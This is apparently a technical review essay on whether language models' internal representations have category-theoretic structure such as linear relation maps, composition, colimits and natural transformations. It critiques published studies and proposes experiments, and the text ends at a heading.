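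In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) used a more flexible linear test on 40 word relations in three models. The error was zero for inflections and derived words and much higher for the other relations. But they measured the error on the same pairs they used to fit the map. Each derivational relation had at most 202 pairs, and the shortest vectors had 300 coordinates, so a map this flexible would generally fit shuffled pairs with zero error too.

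Offsets also can't represent many relations. In the parish register, Dora is the mother of both Ana and Ben. Ana and Ben would need identical vectors for the same offset to lead from each of them to Dora. A matrix avoids this problem because it can send different vectors to the same vector.

Matrices need not commute, which is an advantage for most relations. Someone's mother's employer is rarely their employer's mother, so a system that required all its relation maps to commute would get this wrong. *A Survey of Knowledge Graph Embedding and Their Applications* (2021) gives an example where the maps should commute. A teacher teaches at a school and a professor teaches at a college. The teacher is junior to the professor, and the school is junior to the college, so applying the two relations in either order leads from the teacher to the college.

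Some systems are trained to compose relations. *Modeling Relation Paths for Representation Learning of Knowledge Bases* (2015) combines the vectors for "born in city", "city in state" and "state in country" and scores how well the result agrees with a direct relation. If such a system composes relations correctly, that is partly because its designers trained it to, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces composition.

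Language models also have some additive structure that their designers did not build in. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the vectors for "above" and "left" approximately add up to the vector for "above-left" in a low-dimensional part of the model's space. However, both relations hold between the same two objects, so the sum combines relations rather than chaining them from one object to a second and then to a third.

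Cognitive scientists have tried the same arithmetic on whole networks. They joined all the weights of a trained network into one vector and treated it as a code for the function the network computes. They then combined these vectors in simple additive analogies to obtain the weights of networks that compute new functions.

This regularity is in the weights and does not show that functions compose. If one network multiplies its input by 2 and another by 3, running one after the other multiplies the input by 6, but adding their weights gives a network that multiplies it by 5. The sum also depends on the order of the networks' hidden units. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the function a network computes, but it changes the weight vector and therefore the sum.

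### How many relations have a linear map?

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for relation maps inside language models, mainly the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Given "Miles Davis plays the", GPT-J predicts "trumpet". Let s be the vector at the end of the name in a middle layer, and let o be the last-layer vector from which the model makes its prediction. The layers in between compute o from s in a complicated way, and Hernandez and colleagues approximated this computation by

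o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W gives how much each coordinate of o changes in response to a small change in each coordinate of s. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and the constant vector b over eight examples of each relation. The number β makes the map steeper because W alone underestimated the changes in o.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested linear maps on 47 relations, with more than 10,000 facts. The main score, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same first token. In 48 per cent of the relations, the map matched the model for most subjects. Offsets alone did worse. For company CEOs, no method exceeded 6 per cent, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. A model can therefore answer correctly for a relation even when these methods find no linear map that reproduces its answers.

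Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the maps to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would predict "guitar". For almost all relations, such edits succeeded more often than the map correctly predicted the model's answers. This is good evidence that the model uses the same parts of the vector as the map.

Faithfulness varies just as widely between relations in a newer model. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) measured a faithfulness of 87.5 per cent for countries and their capitals in OLMo-3-7B, but 7.5 per cent for people and their fathers. They chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored, so these figures may be somewhat too high. Faithfulness was also low for "has as mother", so the family category used as an example throughout would fail at its first arrow.

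Rohweder and colleagues could predict much of this variation without using the relation. They measured how strongly a subject's vector in the neutral prompt "… is known for" already favoured the model's eventual answer. Across 28 relations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, so a map may work mainly because the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. Some scores are also misleading because only the first token counts. When the relation was a person's university, the model's answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

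Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Three of the maps give the typical gender for an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic. Each of these maps worked on the subjects of all three relations, with an accuracy of around 0.65. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than represent specific relations.

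Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) found in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* that how well a linear map fits a relation varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the question. A functor assigns one map to each relation, so a researcher who finds a different map for each phrasing has to choose which one the functor assigns.

### Chaining the maps

Two maps of the kind that Hernandez and colleagues fitted don't compose directly. The map for f ends at a last-layer vector from which the model predicts "Dora", but the map for g starts from a middle-layer vector that the model computes while processing "Dora". In category-theoretic terms, the first arrow ends at one object and the second starts at another, so their composite is undefined until someone adds a translation between the two objects.

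*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tried a closely related translation in Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,302 works whose authors the model could name. The logit lens ranked the author among the ten most likely tokens 78 per cent of the time at the end of "[title] was written by". At the position that stands for the author in "The person who wrote [title] died in", it did so no more than 0.1 per cent of the time in any layer from 8 to 26.

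When the researchers replaced the vector at this position with the one that the model computes when it reads the author's name, accuracy on 758 such questions rose from 27 to 39 per cent. They then used half of the authors to fit a linear map from the original vectors to the replacements, but the map did not help with the other half, where accuracy stayed between 23 and 27 per cent. This experiment therefore found no general linear rule for producing the replacements. A shortage of examples may be part of the reason, since half of the authors is at most 651 people, far fewer than the model's 3,584 dimensions.

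The closest published test of composition seems to be in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (2025), by Peng, An and colleagues. They used the scores that Llama 3 models give to possible next words, not the models' internal vectors. They replaced X in "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of" with about 10,000 words. They fitted a linear map from the city scores to the country scores on half of these words, then checked whether it predicted the country scores for the other half.

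They also checked whether each city's largest weight in the map was for the right country. Finally, they trained a model on new facts, such as that someone lives in Shanghai, and checked whether its answer about that person's country changed to match.

| Chain | Correlation on unseen words | Largest weight on the right answer | New facts that carried over (chance level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City to country | 0.89 | 42% | 53.7% (0.8%) |
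| CEO to company | 0.55 | 9% | 4.3% (1.0%) |
| X + 1 to X + 2 | 0.93 | 0% | 0% (9.1%) |

The first row is encouraging, but the last shows why a close match between the two routes isn't enough. The arithmetic map has the highest correlation, but it mostly sends each number to itself. Under this map, X + 1 = 5 would imply X + 2 = 5. The city map has similar errors and links Indianapolis most strongly to India.

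Another limitation is that Peng, An and colleagues chose the second map to make the two routes agree. A stricter test would be to fit the map only on cities and their countries, then apply it to the model's answers about where people live.

The results of Christ and colleagues suggest that a test of composition should also report the score when the first map is left out. Maps that extract a country work on several kinds of subject, and the vector for the Eiffel Tower may already contain information about France. If the map from cities to countries gives France when applied directly to the Eiffel Tower, going through Paris contributes nothing.

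Arithmetic would be a good place to run the full test with internal vectors. Christ and colleagues trained a small model to produce the maps for relations such as "plus 6" and "times 9". For arithmetic relations it had not seen, its maps were right 96 per cent of the time. The map for "plus 2" followed by the map for "plus 3" should match the map for "plus 5", and the map for "plus 4" can serve as a wrong answer for comparison.

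### When a model knows both steps but not the chain

Composition can also be tested through a model's answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave language models 18 two-step tasks. In one, the answer is the birth year of a film's director, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. In another, it is the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". Others involve arithmetic, such as adding 100 and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new question, with no description of the task.

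Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested each step separately. The compositionality gap is the share of wrong answers to the two-step question among the cases where the model gets both single steps right. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it ranged from 20 to 100 per cent across the tasks. Averaged over four representative tasks, the gap fell as models got larger, but it did not close:

| Comparison | Compositionality gap |
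|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% and 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% and 18% |

Reasoning models can write down the director's name before they answer, so their smaller gaps are not evidence about composition within the vectors. Some of the gap also comes from the prompts, because a model has to work out the task from ten examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster as model size increased.

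They then looked at how the 3-billion-parameter model gets its correct answers. They used the logit lens at every layer to see how highly the intermediate answer f(x) ranked among the possible tokens. They scored it 1 if it ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on. Six tasks had too few correct answers to analyse, which left 12.

The English antonym of "bogus" becomes readable in the middle layers, before the Spanish word does, but the name of *Cape Fear*'s director never becomes readable before the birth year appears. Most examples clearly follow one pattern or the other, as 82 per cent have a score for the intermediate answer that is either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Even tasks as similar as adding 10 before doubling and adding 100 before doubling can produce different patterns.

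To check whether the model uses the intermediate answer, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied a vector from one run into another. For example, they could take the vector that contains the antonym of "philosophical" from a run that translates that antonym into German, and put it into a run that translates the antonym of "bogus" into Spanish. On average, such swaps made the original answer less likely and the Spanish translation of the copied antonym more likely, as expected if the second step takes its input from the first. Its German translation also became more likely, so the copied vector contained more than the antonym. The effects were smaller for other tasks.

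The best predictor of the direct pattern was how well an offset, like those in word analogies, fitted the task. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted one offset from the model's initial vector for x to its output vector for g(f(x)). The better the offset fitted, the less readable the intermediate answer was (r² = 0.65), and results were similar in four other models. The correlation was weaker with another decoding method (r² = 0.30). The analysis covers only 12 tasks, and a correlation can't establish that the offset causes the model to skip the intermediate step.

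The pattern correlated only weakly with accuracy (r² = 0.22). The intermediate answer was often readable when the final answer was wrong, so computing f(x) does not guarantee that the model will apply g to it.

### Chains that are not in the training text

A model might know the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear* because some text mentions the film and the year together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled this out by training models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

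More recent models can do better with real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts are likely to state this connection. Without writing out any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step questions, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31 and 7 per cent.

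The ability to compose relations seems to appear late in training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models had to give a person's birth year, which required first finding another person born in the same year. Most did little better than guessing. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, began to do better, and putting 500 tokens of unrelated text before the question removed most of their advantage.

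Part of the difficulty may be that the result of one step is not in the form the next step takes as input. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, studied questions whose intermediate entity had never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then designed networks that run the same layers twice and, between runs, convert the intermediate entity into the vector of an ordinary input token. Two of their three designs answered these questions almost perfectly.

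That result came from training that rewarded only the final answer. When Zhang and Chen trained the networks to predict every token, as language models do, accuracy rose and then declined. So even an architecture that can compose two facts may stop doing so under ordinary training.

### What the direct pattern means for a functor

The functor equation requires the two routes to give the same result, but it does not require the network to compute the intermediate step. The parish register has a column for maternal grandmothers, so a reader can look up someone's grandmother there without first looking up their mother. The register is still a functor as long as this column agrees with the two-step lookup. Similarly, a model that goes straight from *Cape Fear* to 1942 can satisfy the equation.

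The equation fails when a model gives Scorsese as the director, 1942 as Scorsese's birth year, and some other year for the two-step question. The clerk made the same kind of error by entering Gwen as Ben's grandmother. The compositionality gap measures how often a model makes this error when it gets both single steps right. The gap was 39 per cent even for the largest Llama 3 model.

The direct pattern would be a problem for some theories even if every answer were correct. In Healy and Caudell's category, arrows compose by joining connection paths end to end, so the composite from *Cape Fear* to 1942 must pass through whatever represents Scorsese. A path that bypasses this representation is a different arrow, since it can be active when the representation is not. But the logit lens detects only what can be read as a likely next token, so the model might still represent the director in a form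 it misses.

The direct pattern also means the two routes can easily stop agreeing. If a model has stored the director's birth year separately, correcting which director it names for a film may not change the year it gives. The year would update automatically in a model that chains the two steps.

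## Testing for colimits

A researcher can test a chain of relations by comparing two routes. A colimit is harder to test because its definition requires comparing one candidate with every other solution to the same problem. Healy and Caudell define colimits for concepts such as two joined triangles, but a theory by Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos is easier to apply to language models because it gives the colimit as a formula whose numbers are probabilities of the kind a language model produces.

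### Meanings made of continuations

*An Enriched Category Theory of Language* (Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos, 2021) takes pieces of text as objects. It replaces the set of arrows from a text x to a text y with a single number, π(y|x), the probability that y extends x. Mathematicians call this an enriched category. Composing arrows corresponds to multiplying their numbers. In the paper's illustration, the number from "red" to "red firetruck" is 0.02, the number to "red idea" is 0.00001, and the number to "blue sky" is 0 because "blue sky" does not contain "red".

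A copresheaf on this category gives every text c a number f(c) between 0 and 1. These numbers must be compatible with the arrows, which means that π(d|c) × f(c) ≤ f(d) for all texts c and d. Bradley and colleagues define the meaning of a text x as the copresheaf that gives each text c the number π(c|x). The meaning of "red" is therefore a table of all the texts that contain "red" and how likely each one is given "red". Unlike DisCoCat, the theory needs no grammar as input.

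Copresheaves form a category, again with numbers for arrows. The strength of the arrow from f to g is the smallest value of g(c)/f(c) over all texts c, capped at 1. If f(c) is 0, the ratio counts as 1. The strength is therefore 1 exactly when g is at least as large as f for every text.

This second category has a coproduct, which Bradley and colleagues interpret as "or", and a product, which they interpret as "and". With weights w₁ and w₂ between 0 and 1, they prove that these are

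(f or g)(c) = max(w₁f(c), w₂g(c))

(f and g)(c) = min(f(c)/w₁, g(c)/w₂, 1)

Lowering a meaning's weight reduces its influence on the result. One proposed application is to create the concept of a gender-neutral pronoun as the coproduct of "he" and "she".

### The coproduct of "red" and "blue"

Suppose three words can follow "red" or "blue" with the probabilities in the first two columns of this table. None of the three words extends another, so any list of three numbers between 0 and 1 is a copresheaf. Both weights are 1.

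| Next word | After "red" | After "blue" | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| balloon | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| whale | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The coproduct is the maximum, (0.6, 0.3, 0.5). It lies above both "red" and "blue", so the arrow from each of them to the maximum has strength 1. It is also the least such list, because any list Z above both must be at least 0.6 for "truck", 0.3 for "balloon" and 0.5 for "whale". The arrow from the maximum to Z therefore has strength 1 too.

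The mean fails the first condition. It gives "truck" only 0.35 where "red" gives 0.6, so the arrow from "red" to the mean has a strength of 0.35/0.6, or about 0.58. The arrow from "blue" has a strength of 0.5 because of "whale".

The sum lies above both words but is not the least list that does. The maximum also lies above both, so to be the least, the sum would need an arrow of strength 1 to the maximum. The arrow has strength only 0.5, because the sum gives "balloon" 0.6 and the maximum gives it 0.3. The sum is like the set {a, b, c, d} in the earlier example of gluing, which contained everything required and more.

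The product is the minimum, (0.1, 0.3, 0). If the weight of "blue" falls to 0.2, the product becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0), which is closer to "red".

For copresheaves, the average of two meanings is their coproduct only if the two meanings are the same. Averaging is still a tempting way to model "or", and Bradley and colleagues themselves suggest it for a different representation of texts, which uses matrices called density operators. They propose averaging the matrices for "he" and "she" to capture the concept of either.

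### Colimits that every model has

The category of copresheaves contains all colimits. Bradley and colleagues compute each colimit one text at a time. Its value at each text is the least number that is large enough, which always exists because any set of numbers between 0 and 1 has a least upper bound. This argument doesn't depend on the values of the probabilities.

Bradley and Vigneaux (2025) prove in *The Magnitude of Categories of Texts Enriched by Language Models* that every language model that generates one token at a time defines an enriched category. They obtain π(y|x) by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token of y after x. Their examples include a model that always picks the same next token and one that gives all tokens equal probability. Neither model contains any information about colours, but the copresheaves on both categories have a coproduct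 of "red" and "blue". So the existence of colimits among copresheaves is not evidence about training.

Other properties of the category do depend on the model. Bradley and Vigneaux calculate one of them, magnitude, which measures the category's size. Magnitude depends on the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, summed over all prompts, so it differs between a predictable model and a random one. But it doesn't measure whether the model combines meanings correctly.

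In the category as Bradley and colleagues define it, no model's own treatment of the phrase "red or blue" matches the coproduct. The text "red or blue" contains "red" and "blue", so the arrows run from the single words to the phrase. The step from texts to meanings reverses them, so the meaning of the phrase has arrows to the meanings of the words, as a product would. The opposite arrows, which a coproduct needs, have strength 0 because the text "red" does not contain the phrase.

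A useful comparison has to leave out the phrase itself and look only at what follows it, as the table does. But this creates a second difficulty, because a model's probabilities for the next word add up to 1, while the maximum of two different probability distributions always adds up to more than 1. An exact match is therefore impossible, even for a perfect model. For example, if the remaining 0.1 after "red" and after "blue" goes to the same other words in the same proportions, the maximum adds up to 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.5.

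A model could match the coproduct if both weights were 2/3. The coproduct would then be (0.4, 0.2, 0.33) plus 0.07 for the other words, which adds up to 1. This weighted coproduct satisfies a weaker condition, in which the arrows from "red" and "blue" need a strength of only 2/3.

A network can compute a maximum with one ReLU unit, since max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). Bradley and colleagues note that if −ln turns each probability into a distance, their coproduct consists of additions and minimums, and that ReLU networks similarly compute functions built from additions and maximums. They speculate that this similarity could help explain how language models learn meaning. However, a ReLU network with random weights computes functions of the same kind, so the similarity is weak evidence about what training produces.

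### A test of containment

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, tested a closely related idea on real models. They represented a prompt by the scores the model gives to every possible continuation. A continuation's score is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so long continuations are not penalised. To compare two prompts, they sampled 20 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long, and averaged the absolute difference between each continuation's log scores under the two prompts.

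This distance agrees fairly well with people's judgements. Across seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the rank correlation for Falcon-7B averaged 0.66. When Liu and colleagues used only the probabilities of the next token, the correlation averaged 0.22. Bradley and Vigneaux cite this work as experimental support for the theory. The results support the idea that continuations carry much of a text's meaning, but similarity scores do not involve colimits.

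Liu and colleagues also define the minimum and maximum of two meanings, and use the minimum to test which of two sentences implies the other. Let u be "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" and v be "A dog is barking", so that u implies v. They argue that most natural continuations of v also suit u, so the scores of v should lie mostly below those of u, and the minimum of the two should be closer to v. On sentence pairs in which one implies the other, the method beat guessing by 15.7 per cent. With LLaMA-13B, it found the right direction in 64 to 66 per cent of pairs, depending on the distance measure.

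Liu and colleagues ran a similar test of which of two words is more general. They took 14 chains of words, such as puppy, dog, canine, carnivore, predator, animal and organism, and tested all 166 pairs within the chains. They scored each word in paragraphs from a collection of Wikipedia articles. Depending on the model, the results were 12.7 to 18.1 percentage points better than guessing. The pairs overlap heavily, so they provide less evidence than 166 independent pairs would.

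These tests use the minimum, which is a limit. No experiment in the paper or its appendices uses the maximum, the corresponding colimit. The tests use the model's output probabilities, so they do not show whether any vector inside the model acts as a limit or a colimit.

In fact, the minimum does no real work in the tests. Suppose that two sampled continuations have these scores:

| Continuation | u | v | Minimum | Maximum |
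|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If we measure distance in doublings, the minimum is 0 and 1 from v, an average of 0.5, and 2 and 0 from u, an average of 1. It is closer to v, so by this test, u implies v. The maximum would lead to the same conclusion, because on average it is 0.5 from u and 1 from v.

With this distance measure, the test picks whichever prompt has the higher average log score, for any scores. The distance from the minimum to v counts only the continuations where v scores higher, and the distance to u counts only those where u scores higher, so the difference between the two distances equals the difference between the prompts' average log scores. A version of the test that used the maximum would always pick the same prompt.

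A higher average can have causes other than containment. The sentence that implies the other is usually more detailed, and a more detailed prompt may make any continuation easier to predict. A common word may also score higher than a rare one in most paragraphs, whatever the two words mean. Liu and colleagues compare the word results only with guessing, so a comparison with word frequency would be useful.

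They also report that the predicted hierarchy almost never contains a loop, although they did nothing to prevent loops. This is less surprising if the test compares averages. If every comparison used the same paragraphs, the test would rank the words by a single number, and a ranking cannot contain a loop.

### Polytopes

Evidence from activations comes from research on the geometry of concepts. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), Kiho Park and colleagues found that a concept with several members, such as "animal", corresponds to the polytope spanned by its members' vectors. A polytope is a shape with flat sides and corners. Here it is typically a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions.

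A simplex does have a universal property. It is the coproduct of its corners in the category whose objects are convex sets (sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points) and whose arrows are the maps that preserve weighted averages. For example, if the corners of a triangle go to the numbers 1, 2 and 4, there is exactly one way to extend the map to the rest of the triangle. The midpoint of the first two corners has to go to 1.5, and every other point is determined in the same way.

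A square does not have this property, because its centre is the midpoint of both diagonals. A map that sends the corners, in order, to 1, 2, 4 and 8 would have to send the centre to 2.5, the midpoint of 1 and 4, and also to 5, the midpoint of 2 and 8. No such map exists, so the square is not the coproduct of its corners.

Even so, finding a simplex in a network is weak evidence of learning. Any three vectors that do not lie on one line form a triangle. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, up to 4,097 random vectors will almost certainly form a simplex, so the members of "animal" would form one even in an untrained network, as long as their vectors were in general position. The researcher also builds the simplex from the members' vectors, without using the vector that the model computes for the word "animal".

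Park and colleagues' result on hierarchy may be more informative. They found that the relation between broader and narrower concepts corresponds to perpendicular directions. But random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this result needs a null comparison as well. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry of such hierarchies to which words appear together in text. If that is right, the geometry reflects the training data, but a simple table of co-occurrence counts might have much of the same geometry.

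### Lattices

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) is the closest published test for a colimit in activations. It builds on an earlier study by Xiong and Steffen Staab, which covered only models that fill in missing words.

Both use formal concept analysis, which starts from a table of objects and attributes. A concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes, where the attributes are all those the objects share and the objects are all those that have every attribute in the set. One concept is below another if its objects are among the other's objects. For any table, these concepts form a complete lattice, an ordering in which every collection of concepts has a least upper bound (its join, which is the colimit) and a greatest lower bound (its meet, which is the limit).

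Xiong derives such a table from a model's vectors. Each attribute, such as "can fly", gets a direction and a threshold, and an object has the attribute if its vector reaches the threshold in that direction. Xiong proves that the resulting concepts form a complete lattice. But the proof works for any vectors, directions and thresholds, including random ones, so the colimits exist whatever the network has learned, as with copresheaves.

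This table might not match the real attributes of things. Xiong tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on concepts from WordNet, a database that records which English words name kinds of other things. Xiong averaged the last-layer vectors of each concept's synonyms to get the concept's vector, and used GPT-4o, another language model, to choose the attributes and label which concepts had them. Xiong then fitted a direction for each attribute.

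For Llama 3.1 and animals, the fitted directions recovered the attributes with an F1 score of 82.5, compared with 45.3 for random directions. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found.) In recovering which concepts are kinds of others, the fitted directions scored 77.1, compared with 66.7 for a simpler method based on averages. For Mistral and plants, however, they scored 57.1 on this second task, below the simpler method's 60.5.

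Xiong then tested joins directly by sampling 200 pairs of concepts in each of five domains and ranking all the candidates by how well they matched each pair's join. The correct answer was the pair's closest shared ancestor in WordNet. The method ranked this ancestor higher than random scoring or similarity to the average of the two vectors did. This is the right kind of test, because the colimit has to match something the researcher did not build from the two parts. But the test has three problems.

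The first is the scoring formula. Suppose that dogs have fur, cannot fly and breathe, while sparrows have no fur, can fly and breathe. Their join should keep only what they share:

| Attribute | Dog | Sparrow | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has fur | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Can fly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Breathes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smaller values describe something that breathes, which fits "animal", while the larger values describe a flying animal with fur. Xiong's proof correctly keeps only the shared attributes, but the formula for scoring joins takes the larger value of each attribute. If the experiment used that formula, it did not measure joins in Xiong's lattice.

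The second problem is the choice of pairs. Xiong required each pair to have a shared descendant as well as a shared ancestor. WordNet's hierarchy is close to a tree, so in most pairs that share a descendant, one concept probably includes the other, as "bird" includes "eagle", and their join is just the broader concept.

The third is that many of the answers are upper bounds but not least upper bounds. For horse and zebra, the top answer was "equid", which is about as specific as it could be. But for dog and wolf, "predator" and "animal" came before "canine", and for eagle and falcon, "animal" came before "raptor". The meets were worse, and for horse and zebra they included "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a zebra.

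### Averages and best guesses

Some papers use the word "colimit" for operations that lack the universal property. Tamim (2025), in *Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics*, uses it to explain federated averaging, a way of training a network on data that cannot leave its owners. For example, each hospital trains its own copy of the network on its patients' records, and a server then averages the copies' weights. Tamim describes the ideal global model as the colimit of the hospitals' representations and asserts that averaging works because it approximates this colimit. The paper gives no proof, and its three case studies concern other claims.

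The average of two networks' weights, like their sum, depends on the order of the hidden units. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU units can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the hidden units gives a second network that also computes x. The incoming and outgoing weights are both (1, −1) in the first network and (−1, 1) in the second, so every weight averages to zero and the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

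If averaging computed a colimit, swapping hidden units would make no difference, because replacing an object in a diagram with an isomorphic one leaves the colimit the same up to isomorphism. In practice, the copies in federated averaging usually start from the same weights, which makes such swaps less likely. Averaging then works because of this shared starting point, not because of a universal property.

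The category is also a problem. Tamim's arrows are paths along which one representation gradually turns into another, and chaining two arrows joins their paths end to end. If the global model were a colimit, every path from hospital 1's representation to any suitable target would begin with the path to the global model. A path that starts in another direction is a counterexample.

Fabregat-Hernández, Palanca and Botti (2025), in *Transparent Semantic Spaces*, look for a colimit among texts instead of copresheaves. They start from the words before and after a gap, such as "she drank" and "this morning". They identify the colimit of these two contexts with the most likely way to fill the gap, perhaps "she drank coffee this morning". The word-embedding method Word2Vec learns to make a similar prediction, so the result would connect a universal property with a real training objective.

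However, the most likely solution is generally not universal. "She drank tea this morning" also contains both contexts, so the colimit would need an arrow to it. Under Fabregat-Hernández and colleagues' definition for texts of the same length, the arrow from the coffee sentence to the tea sentence has strength 0, because neither contains the other. Their formula for the colimit requires this strength to be positive, since both contexts can lead to the tea sentence. The most likely filler can therefore be a colimit only if no other filler ever occurs in the text.

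### Testing "red or blue"

No published study appears to have compared a model's own continuations of "A or B" with the coproduct of its continuations of A and B. The experiment would be cheap. A researcher chooses a neutral opening, such as "She pointed at the", and a fixed list of next words. The researcher then records the model's probabilities after "red", after "blue" and after "red or blue". For the numbers in the earlier example, the possible rules predict:

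| Rule | truck | balloon | whale | Ratio of truck to balloon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coproduct with both weights at 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Last colour only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.3 |

The sum doesn't need a separate row because it is twice the mean. The most informative words are those that can follow both colours, such as "balloon". Unlike the maximum, the mean gives a word credit for following both.

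The third rule is included because the model might respond mostly to the nearest word, which in "red or blue" is "blue". The researcher should therefore also test "blue or red". For a fair comparison, each of the two main rules should have two adjustable weights, fitted on half of the next words and tested on the other half. Repeating the fit with an unrelated word in place of "red" would give a null comparison.

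The mean may well describe the model better than the coproduct does. If half of the writers who use "red or blue" go on as they would after "red" and half as they would after "blue", the mean is the best prediction, and training rewards good predictions. The model would then understand "or" perfectly well, but the coproduct would be the wrong description of how. Researchers could still calculate coproducts from the model's probabilities, as they can for any model.

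A second experiment could improve on Xiong's test of activations. People, not a language model, would choose and label the attributes, and the researcher would fit the directions on one set of concepts and test them on others. The pairs would be ones like dog and wolf, where neither concept includes the other. The vector for "canine" would then have to meet two conditions:

- It has no attribute that the vector for "dog" or the vector for "wolf" lacks.
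- Any other concept that meets the first condition, such as "carnivore" or "animal", has no attribute that "canine" lacks.

Uniqueness is automatic in an ordered collection, so these two conditions are the whole universal property. The researcher should report the two results separately. "Animal" meets the first condition but not the second, because "canine" has attributes that "animal" lacks. A vector with no attributes would meet the first condition for every pair, so testing that condition alone would favour the vaguest concepts.

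## Comparing the structure across different networks

A theory of meaning is about concepts, so if it describes trained networks correctly, two networks that have learned the same concepts should share the structure it assumes, even if they differ in width, number of layers and training data. Researchers have compared many pairs of networks, but the usual methods test for much less than a shared category-theoretic structure.

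### Scores, maps and natural transformations

The least demanding comparison is a similarity score. A researcher runs both networks on the same items and checks whether items that are close together in network A are also close together in network B. This doesn't require comparing vectors from A directly with vectors from B, so the networks can have different widths.

It is harder to find a map between the two vector spaces that takes each item's vector in A to the same item's vector in B. Suppose each network represents four items by single numbers:

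| Item | Network A | Network B | Nearest neighbour in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0 | 0 | Bee |
| Bee | 1 | 1 | Ant |
| Crab | 3 | 3 | Bee |
| Dog | 7 | 100 | Crab |

Suppose one network places three items at 0, 1 and 7, and another places the same items at 0, 1 and 100. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so a score based on nearest neighbours is perfect. But no map of the form ax + b takes the first set of positions to the second, because a map that takes 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 leaves every number unchanged, including 7.

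A map between two networks' representations is stronger evidence of shared structure than a high similarity score only if the researcher restricts the kind of map allowed. An unrestricted linear map can often fit even shuffled items, and it can stretch one axis and so change which items are neighbours. Rotations and reflections preserve all distances and angles, so if one of them matches the items exactly, the similarity scores are perfect too.

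A natural transformation must also respect the relations between items. Let M be the map from A's vectors to B's, and let T_A and T_B be the two networks' maps for the same relation. The requirement is

M(T_A(v)) = T_B(M(v))

Two networks, A and B, could have identical vectors for everyone in the parish register, so that M can leave every vector unchanged. The map for "has as mother" could still take Ben to Dora in A and to Eva in B, because relation maps also depend on the weights of later layers. Every similarity score would be perfect, and M would match the vectors exactly, but the equation would fail for Ben.

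If both relation maps were exact, the equation would hold for any M that matches the items, because both sides would equal B's vector for the correct mother. The equation is therefore most informative where the relation maps make errors, which they usually do.

A natural transformation compares two functors from the same category of concepts. An equivalence of categories doesn't need that shared category. It consists of a functor from network A's category to network B's and another one back, such that a round trip takes every object to an isomorphic one. The two categories can be equivalent even if A has two isomorphic objects for "sofa" and "couch" and B has only one.

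### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

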